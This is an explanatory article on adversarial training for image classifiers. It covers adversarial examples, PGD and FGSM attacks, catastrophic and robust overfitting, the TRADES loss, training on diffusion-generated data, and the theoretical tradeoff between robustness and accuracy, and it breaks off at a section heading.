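# Adversarial training, the robust features it produces, and why it gives no formal guarantee

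## Background: small changes to an input that alter a classifier's answer

Adversarial training is a method of training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Someone who knows an ordinary network's inner workings can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network, which had named the object correctly, now gets it wrong, often with high confidence. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Adversarial training produces these examples throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The trained network is much harder to fool and relies on different patterns in the image, but the method does not prove that it will withstand changes nobody has found.

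Safety researchers care about worst-case inputs because good average performance gives little assurance about a system that someone is trying to break. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) listed self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection among the applications that people would have reason to attack. The same worry applies to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that any input might trigger harmful behaviour, and an attacker is free to search for one that does.

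### Images, scores, losses and gradients

Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification, and most of it from two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. It became a standard test through a contest whose 2012 edition had 1,431,167 annotated images in 1,000 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

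A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them all by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

A classifier takes in these numbers and puts out one score for each class. It computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic, governed by a large number of adjustable quantities called weights. In the standard method, described in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

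The loss measures how wrong a network's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. For each weight, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The full list of slopes is the gradient. After many passes over the training images, the loss is low and most answers are right.

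The same calculation can give slopes for the input instead of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, and it shows which values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss fastest. Ordinary training doesn't use this list, but an attacker can keep the weights fixed and use it to adjust the image, increasing the loss until the classifier's answer changes.

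### How researchers found the effect

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research back to 2004, when work on spam filters showed that a few well-chosen edits, such as misspelling suspicious words or adding innocent ones, could get a still-readable message past a simple filter. By 2013, Biggio's group was using gradients to evade more complex classifiers, including neural networks.

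The discovery that made the subject famous came in the same year from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who were not working on a security problem. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* named the altered images "adversarial examples" and reported that the researchers could make one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In the paper's best-known illustration, AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled a set of quite different photographs "ostrich" after they were altered. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255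 steps between black and full brightness.

Random noise did far less damage than these adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong left none correct. The adversarial changes also carried over from one network to another, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights. When Szegedy and colleagues computed changes against one digit network and fed the altered images to a smaller one, the smaller network got 20.3% of them wrong, though somewhat stronger random noise had caused it no errors.

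A year later came the first widely known explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that many tiny changes simply add up. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. An attacker who may shift each value by at most some small amount ε (epsilon) should raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All the shifts then push the total the same way, and the score moves by

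$$\varepsilon \times (\text{average size of a weight}) \times (\text{number of input values}).$$

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the average weight has size 0.05. With 3,072 input values, the score moves by about 1.5. With 150,000 values, roughly the input size of a network for ImageNet photographs, it moves by 75. In both cases, no single value changes by more than one hundredth of its range. Random noise of the same size has hardly any effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel.

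Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and supported this with an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the input gradient. On MNIST digits, with ε at 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images. That ε is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. The attack was also fast enough to run during training. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit network, but their method of finding them was too slow for wider use. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal blend of the losses on clean and freshly attacked images, and the error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2%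 and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, so the benefit came from choosing the worst direction.

That success calls for some caution, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and the improved network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. The linear account also has not settled what causes these vulnerabilities. More than ten years later, Rando and colleagues write that the field has struggled to understand fully why they exist.

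### Which changes an attacker may make

Any classifier will fail if the attacker can replace a cat with a dog. A claim of robustness therefore needs a statement of which changes count, and this is the perturbation set, usually written Δ. In most research it contains every change whose size is at most ε, and the size is nearly always one of two measures:

- The **l-infinity size** is the largest change to any single value. Under an l-infinity limit the attacker may alter every value in the image, but none of them by more than ε.
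- The **l2 size** is the straight-line distance between the two images: square the change to each value, add up the squares, and take the square root. Under an l2 limit the attacker has a total budget and may spread it thinly or spend it in one place.

The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is an l-infinity size of 8/255. The attacker can change each of an image's 3,072 values separately by up to eight steps on the original 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and a red value of 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, because values cannot go below 0.

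Under an l2 limit of 0.5, by contrast, an attacker could change one colour value by half its range, about 127 steps, and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each. A network that withstands changes within one kind of limit may not withstand changes within the other. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes tasks for both.

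These sets approximate a condition that is hard to write down, which is that a person would give every image in the set the same label. The approximation fails when ε is too big. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then label it correctly. Even at a sensible ε, the set leaves out many changes that a person would ignore, such as a slight rotation of a photograph, which changes many pixel values by large amounts. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, say that the right set depends on the domain. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to these small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and call it a "toy" problem that remains "largely unsolved to this day".

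### From average loss to worst-case loss

With a perturbation set in hand, the aim of training can be stated exactly. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over images and labels from the source 𝒟 that supplies the data. Ordinary training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\text{ordinary expected loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

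Adversarial training aims at a different one, in which δ is a change from the perturbation set:

$$\text{worst-case expected loss} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The second formula is the average, over images and their labels, of the largest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause. The maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own most damaging change. For example, if two test images have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 when unaltered, the ordinary loss is 0.2. If the worst allowed changes raise those losses to 0.2 and 5.0, the worst-case loss is 2.6, which can't be predicted from the ordinary loss alone.

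Ordinary training reduces a classifier's average loss but does not directly reduce its worst-case loss. In *Lecture 11*, a set of MIT course notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) conclude that adversarial examples should not really be surprising, since the usual training objective does not account for an adversary.

If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, which guarantees that no attack within the allowed set can succeed on that image. In practice, an attack searches for the worst-case loss, but the high loss it finds may not be the largest possible.

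### Four kinds of accuracy

Because of that gap, a single network has several accuracy figures, which are easy to confuse. For example, a test might use ten images, one attack, and one verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed change alters the network's answer.

| Images | Correct when unaltered? | Does a harmful allowed change exist? | Does the attack find one? | Does the verifier prove there is none? |
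|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 5–6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8–9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | no | – | – | – |

**Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly: nine out of ten, or 90%.

**Empirical robust accuracy** is the share of images that the classifier still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks. It misclassifies images 8 and 9 after the attacks, which leaves 70%.

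**True robust accuracy** is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Image 7 is also excluded, because a change in the set makes the model misclassify it, even though the attack didn't find that change. True robust accuracy is therefore 60%.

**Certified accuracy** is the share of images for which there is a proof that the classifier is correct under every allowed change. Images 5 and 6 are safe, but the verifier could not prove it, so certified accuracy is only 40%.

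The four figures always fall in the same order, though some may be equal: clean accuracy is the highest, followed by empirical, true and certified robust accuracy. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy because making no change is one of the allowed changes. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states this relation in terms of error rates. An attack can only reveal failures that exist, so empirical accuracy cannot be lower than true robust accuracy. A valid proof can only cover images that are safe, so certified accuracy cannot be higher than true robust accuracy. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) therefore treats certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy against an adversary, and contrasts it with results against a fixed set of attacks.

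For a real network, the column showing whether a harmful change exists is usually missing. Even if colour values could move only in whole steps, a limit of 8/255 would allow up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, and the number of possible images would have about 3,780 digits, too many to try one by one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the general problem of checking them all as computationally intractable. Without that column, a researcher testing the network above would see 90%, 70% and 40%, and could conclude only that the true figure is somewhere from 40% to 70%.

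A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained an early CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to 8/255. It had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but scored 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be no higher than 45.8%.

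## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss by alternating between an attack and a weight update. For each batch of training images, the attack keeps the weights fixed and searches for allowed changes to the images that raise the loss as much as possible. The update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, which keep their original labels. Most adversarial training uses an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues also used for the CIFAR-10 network described above.

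### One training step

PGD moves the image uphill on the loss in small steps. The name contains "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Under an l-infinity limit, each step follows the formula

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves by the same amount α, up or down, however steep or shallow its slope is. The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns any value that has left the perturbation set to the nearest allowed value. (Under an l2 limit, projection instead shrinks the whole change until its l2 size is back to ε.)

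The search begins at a random point in the perturbation set. A full pass through the training data then looks like this, with N for the number of attack steps and η for the size of the weight update:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    repeat N times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        clip δ to the range from −ε to ε
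        clip x + δ to the range of valid colour values
    h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · h
```

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 and α to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale and took seven steps. Suppose the random start moves a colour value from 100 to 97, and increasing this value raises the loss at every step. The first five steps move it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth would take it to 109, so projection puts it back to 108, the highest value allowed, and the seventh leaves it there. The attack adjusts the other 3,071 values at the same time. It recalculates all the slopes after each step, so a value can reverse direction if its slope changes sign.

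PGD can stop at a peak in the loss that is not the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different peaks, far apart, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better, but accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist. During training they used only one random start at a time for each image, since each image is reused many times and gets a new start each time.

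In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised robustness a great deal but lowered clean accuracy. After ordinary training, their larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly but only 3.5% under a twenty-step attack. Adversarial training changed these figures to 87.3% and 45.8%. A narrower version of the network, also trained adversarially, reached only 79.4% and 43.7%. The smallest networks could learn from ordinary images, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every input. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the network having to keep a whole box around each training image, instead of a single point, on the correct side of its decision boundary, which can require a much more complicated boundary.

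### Why the update uses the gradient at the worst input

The weight update treats the attacked image as an ordinary training image. This needs some justification, because the worst change to the image depends on the weights, and the update does not account for that.

A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s shows that, under certain conditions, ignoring it is correct. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

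$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary weight gradient, taken at the worst input. A small change in the weights may also shift the worst perturbation, δ*, but this shift has almost no effect on the loss because δ* is either at a peak of the loss or at the edge of the perturbation set. For example, if the loss is θδ − δ²/2 with a single weight θ = 2, the worst δ is 2. With δ fixed there, the loss rises at a rate of 2 as θ grows. If δ is instead allowed to change with θ, the worst-case loss is θ²/2, and its slope at θ = 2 is also 2.

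Real networks do not meet these conditions. Most contain a component called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues regard this as harmless because training practically never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD may not find the worst change. They answer that the theorem still holds for a smaller set of changes in which the one PGD found is the worst, so the update at least reduces the loss on that adversarial example.

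How much a training update achieves depends on the quality of the attack. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an extreme example with one weight θ, one input x′ between −1 and 1, and a loss of max(θx′, 0)². At θ = 1, the worst input is x′ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 2, so an update would improve the network. But the loss is also flat at x′ = 0, and if the attack stops there, the gradient with respect to θ is zero and the update leaves θ unchanged. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves, under further smoothness assumptions, that training converges if each attack comes close enough to a maximum by a stated measure.

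Even a perfect attack can lead to an update that raises the worst-case loss if several changes to the input tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues had derived from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at any one of the worst inputs, unless it is zero, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that this is false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*. Volkan Cevher, one of the researchers, gives a counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then the absolute value of θ, which is lowest at θ = 0, where every δ ties with a loss of zero. An attack may return δ = 1, where the gradient is 1, and the update then lowers θ to, say, −0.1. This raises the worst-case loss to 0.1, because δ = −1 is now the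 most damaging change. A smaller step would still raise the loss, but by less.

Near-ties are common in practice. Cevher shows that attacks from different random starts end at clearly different changes with similar losses, consistent with the many equally high peaks that Mądry and colleagues had found. Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed computing several adversarial examples for each update and combining their weight gradients into one direction that lowers the worst-case loss. In the toy example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are 1 and −1, so an equal mixture is zero and θ correctly does not move. On CIFAR-10 the method made robustness rise faster early in training, but only for networks with smooth components and without batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals. Latorre and colleagues report that plain PGD training still works better for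 the usual networks, which have ReLU and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem makes the standard update plausible, but most of the evidence for using that update comes from experiments.

### Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, since N attack steps require N extra gradient calculations for each weight update. The obvious way to reduce this is to return to Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes a colour value of 100 directly to 108 or 92.

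Training on FGSM examples can fail completely on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues trained their larger network this way, and it correctly classified 95.1% of images altered by FGSM, compared with 90.3% of unaltered images. It classified none correctly under PGD. The network had learned to handle one narrow type of altered image, and FGSM no longer found the changes that would fool it.

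Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the failure comes on suddenly and named it catastrophic overfitting. In their setting, they avoided it with little extra computation by starting the single step from a random point and making it slightly longer than ε. Their network reached 46.1% accuracy under a fifty-step PGD attack after about 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training with the same software speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. When they started from the unaltered image or lengthened the step to twice ε, however, accuracy under PGD fell to 0%.

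*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such collapse. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone testing only with FGSM would have thought the network had become about twice as robust.

They traced the collapse to the shape of the loss. A single step finds the worst change if the loss is close to linear throughout the perturbation set. To measure this, they compared the direction of the gradient at an image with its direction at a random point nearby. The two directions were fairly similar early in training but diverged when the collapse happened. The gradient at the image then no longer pointed towards the harmful changes, so FGSM missed them and the model no longer trained on them.

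On this account, the random start helps mainly because it makes the average change smaller, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the randomness and shortening the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping in both cases, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% with the shorter step and 45.6% with the random start. They also found that the random start protected networks only up to an ε of about 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

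Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss when the gradients at an image and at a nearby point differ. It prevented the collapse at larger values of ε and brought single-step training close to ten-step PGD training. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) describe an alternative that takes less compute. It starts from stronger noise and does not clip the result, but they note that larger perturbations still require an explicit penalty. The leading methods for CIFAR-10 still use the multi-step attack despite the extra computation.

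### TRADES: separate terms for accuracy and stability

PGD training in its basic form computes the loss only on attacked images. Zhang and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss called TRADES that deals with clean accuracy and robustness in separate terms:

$$\text{TRADES loss} = L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

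The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a second list of probabilities departs from a first. It equals the sum, over all classes, of the first list's probability times the natural logarithm of its ratio to the second list's probability. It is zero when the lists are the same.

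If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 after the attack, the ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. The total is about 0.33 when β is 1 and about 1.24 when β is 5. Nearly all of the larger total comes from the divergence term.

The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the label, so it penalises any change in the network's output, even on an image the network already misclassifies. The attack is still a form of PGD, but it maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It has to start away from the original image because the divergence is at its minimum at that image, so its gradient there is zero.

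The number β sets the balance. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. Larger values put more weight on keeping the answer stable, which usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The best setting depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. As they raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy barely changed, peaking at 71.3% with β at 3 and ending at 70.7%. Earlier work had found that a β of 5 was best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that had long led the field.

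### Robust overfitting and the need for more data

Multi-step training has a slower failure called robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020. After a certain point in training, robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall, although the loss on the training images keeps going down and clean accuracy holds steady. The network resists strong attacks on its training images, but that resistance carries over less and less to new ones. Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, comes from a weak attack that the network has learned to evade.

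A simple remedy is to stop training early. In a common version that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers set aside 1,024 training images, attack them after every epoch, and keep the weights that did best against these attacks.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to the training objective. The attack in standard training maximises the cross-entropy loss, but a real attacker wants a wrong answer, and the change that gives the highest loss may not produce one. Suppose one allowed change to the input leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and two other classes with 0.30 each. The model still answers correctly, with a loss of 0.92. Another allowed change leaves the correct class with 0.45 and a single rival with 0.50, so the model answers wrongly even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that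 maximises cross-entropy selects the first change and misses the error.

Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker minimise the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The network still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting images. In Cevher's plots for CIFAR-10, this version showed no robust overfitting. But it requires a separate search for each wrong class, nine on CIFAR-10, and has not replaced the standard objective in the leading recipes.

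Those recipes rely on more data instead, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that to help. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, published in 2018, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. They studied an artificial problem with two classes and d numbers per input. Each number carries a faint signal about the class, hidden in random noise whose spread grows with the fourth root of d. A single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier with an error rate below 1%. To withstand changes of l-infinity size ε, however, any learning method at all needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to

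$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}.$$

The gap arises because many small changes to an input add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. When a classifier is built from one example, its weights are mostly noise, which does little harm on ordinary inputs but gives an attacker a lot to exploit. Using more examples averages out the noise.

The theorem shows that such a gap can exist, but it does not directly cover photographs. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second artificial problem, where every input value is +1 or −1 before the attack, and found that a simple rounding step removes the gap. Still, a shortage of data is consistent with robust overfitting, where robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new ones.

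### The recipe now in use

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training images, so most of the recent results rely on adding images from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. The diffusion model is trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so this adds no new photographs. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call adding generated images arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Wu and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images and kept the final weights instead of using early stopping.

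For WideResNets on CIFAR-10, the usual settings are these:

- **Attack:** ten PGD steps of 2/255 within an l-infinity limit of 8/255.
- **Loss:** TRADES with β at 5.
- **Data:** between 1 million and 50 million generated images, mixed with the real ones so that about 80% of the images in training are generated.
- **Weight averaging:** a second copy of the weights changes slowly, keeping 99.5% of its old value and taking 0.5% from the current weights at each update. This smoother copy becomes the final network.

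The ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). An attack step takes somewhat less computation than a weight update because it needs slopes for the image but not for the weights. Training also runs much longer than usual. Huang and colleagues report about two minutes per epoch on four Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, 2,400 epochs take around 80 hours.

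The next table gives results that Huang and colleagues collected for WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The first number in each network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a standard design. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
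|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Accuracy rose with more data in both columns, but the amount of training and the size of the network changed too, so the table does not isolate the effect of the images. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs each time and varied only the share of generated images, drawn from a pool of 50 million. With real images alone, the network scored 77.2% on unaltered images and 56.9% under a forty-step PGD attack. It scored 88.9% and 62.6% when one image in ten was generated, and 94.4% and 73.8% when nine in ten were. Training on generated images alone gave 73.6% under attack, almost as high as the best mixture. Vision transformers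 need a lot of data, so these gains may be larger than a convolutional network would show. Bartoldson and colleagues took the approach furthest, training on 300 million generated images and reaching 74% under AutoAttack.

It is less clear why the generated images help so much, since they all derive from the same 50,000 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues found that higher-quality images gave better results for the same amount of computing. Huang and colleagues suggest that quality may not be the main factor, and cite earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

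Huang and colleagues also found a second use for the diffusion model. To remove noise from a picture, the model computes long lists of numbers in its inner layers that describe what the picture contains. Their method, diffusion representation alignment, trains the classifier to form a similar description. The classifier receives the attacked image, and the diffusion model, whose weights stay fixed, receives the original image with a little random noise. A small additional network translates the classifier's inner description into the diffusion model's format, and the loss gains a term that rewards a close match:

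$$\text{total loss} = \text{adversarial training loss} - \lambda \times \text{similarity of the two descriptions}$$

Here similarity means the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and Huang and colleagues set λ to 1.2. The method added about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10. The finished classifier doesn't need the diffusion model, so running it takes no extra computation.

The improvements were consistent but small compared with those from extra data. With 20 million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 67.3% to 67.9%. Without them, it rose from 55.3% to 57.7%. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, one convolutional network improved from 54.3% to 56.4%. Clean accuracy rose in all three cases.

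Using a diffusion model as the guide mattered. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier with the same architecture on the same kind of noisy images and used its inner descriptions as the target instead. With 1 million generated images, accuracy under attack was 63.4% for the standard recipe with no target, 64.1% with the diffusion model's descriptions, and 62.6% with the classifier's. On ImageNet, they tried descriptions from three well-known general-purpose image networks, and training collapsed within a few epochs each time.

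## Why training on worst-case inputs changes the features a network uses

An attack can shift every input value by up to ε, which is enough to reverse a faint pattern but makes little difference to a strong one. Ordinary training teaches a network to use both, because both help predict the label. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the faint ones.

### Strong and weak features in a linear classifier

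Suppose there are two classes, and a linear classifier computes the margin for an input of the first class as a weighted sum of the input values. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the worst l-infinity change shifts every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The margin then becomes

$$\text{worst-case margin} = \sum_i w_i x_i \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose an input has one strong feature, with a value of 1 and a weight of 1, and 100 weak features, each with a value of 0.05 and a weight of 0.1. The strong feature contributes 1.0 to the margin and the weak ones together contribute 0.5, so the clean margin is 1.5. The weights add up to 11, so an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 1.1, to 0.4. A classifier that ignores the weak features has a smaller clean margin of 1.0 but a larger worst-case margin of 0.9.

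The weak features do harm under attack because ε is larger than their values. The attack turns each 0.05 into −0.05, so together they contribute −0.5 instead of 0.5, whereas the strong feature only falls from 1 to 0.9. Ordinary training therefore favors larger weights on the weak features, while adversarial training favors weights of zero. Which features are worth keeping depends on ε. If it were 0.02, the weak features would still help in the worst case, and the classifier would have a worst-case margin of 1.28 with them, compared with 0.98 without them.

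### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

In that example the classifier answers correctly with or without the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which a classifier needs the weak features to get the last few per cent of answers right. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
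- Each weak feature equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the strong feature gives the right answer 95% of the time, and a single weak feature has the right sign only about 52% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01. The average is then centered four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attack with ε = 2η = 0.08 shifts this center from 0.04 to −0.04 and makes the sign wrong almost every time. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.92.

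Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this conflict, including non-linear ones. For any ε of at least 2η,

$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error rate}.$$

When p is 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has a true robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof compares attacked inputs from the +1 class with unaltered inputs from the −1 class. The attacker can shift every weak feature of a +1 input by 2η, which gives those features the same distribution as in a −1 input. Only the strong feature still differs. It is +1 in 95% of the attacked inputs and 5% of the unaltered ones, so any particular input is at most 19 times as common in the attacked group as in the unaltered group. The classifier must answer +1 to be right on an attacked input, but that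 answer is an error when the same input is an unaltered −1. Its success rate under attack is therefore at most 19 times its clean error rate.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that, in this problem, ordinary training of a standard type of linear classifier gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

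The theorem assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that nothing else robust in the input can correct it. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give perfect accuracy and perfect robustness. The theorem also assumes that the attacker's limit is large enough to cover the whole gap between the classes in the weak features. The bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the problem, so it does not result from a shortage of training data. In the result by Schmidt and colleagues described above, by contrast, robust learning was possible but needed more examples.

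Photographs may not meet these assumptions. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assumed no classifier is both robust and very accurate, and that many researchers consider humans to be such a classifier for images. They answer that today's networks may still get some of their accuracy from brittle features, and would lose it if trained to ignore those features.

Their experiments with a linear classifier on MNIST digits largely matched the theory. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain threshold. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and reduced robustness. Adversarial training could raise a network's clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly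 on MNIST, but lowered it with larger training sets.

### Testing for non-robust features in photographs

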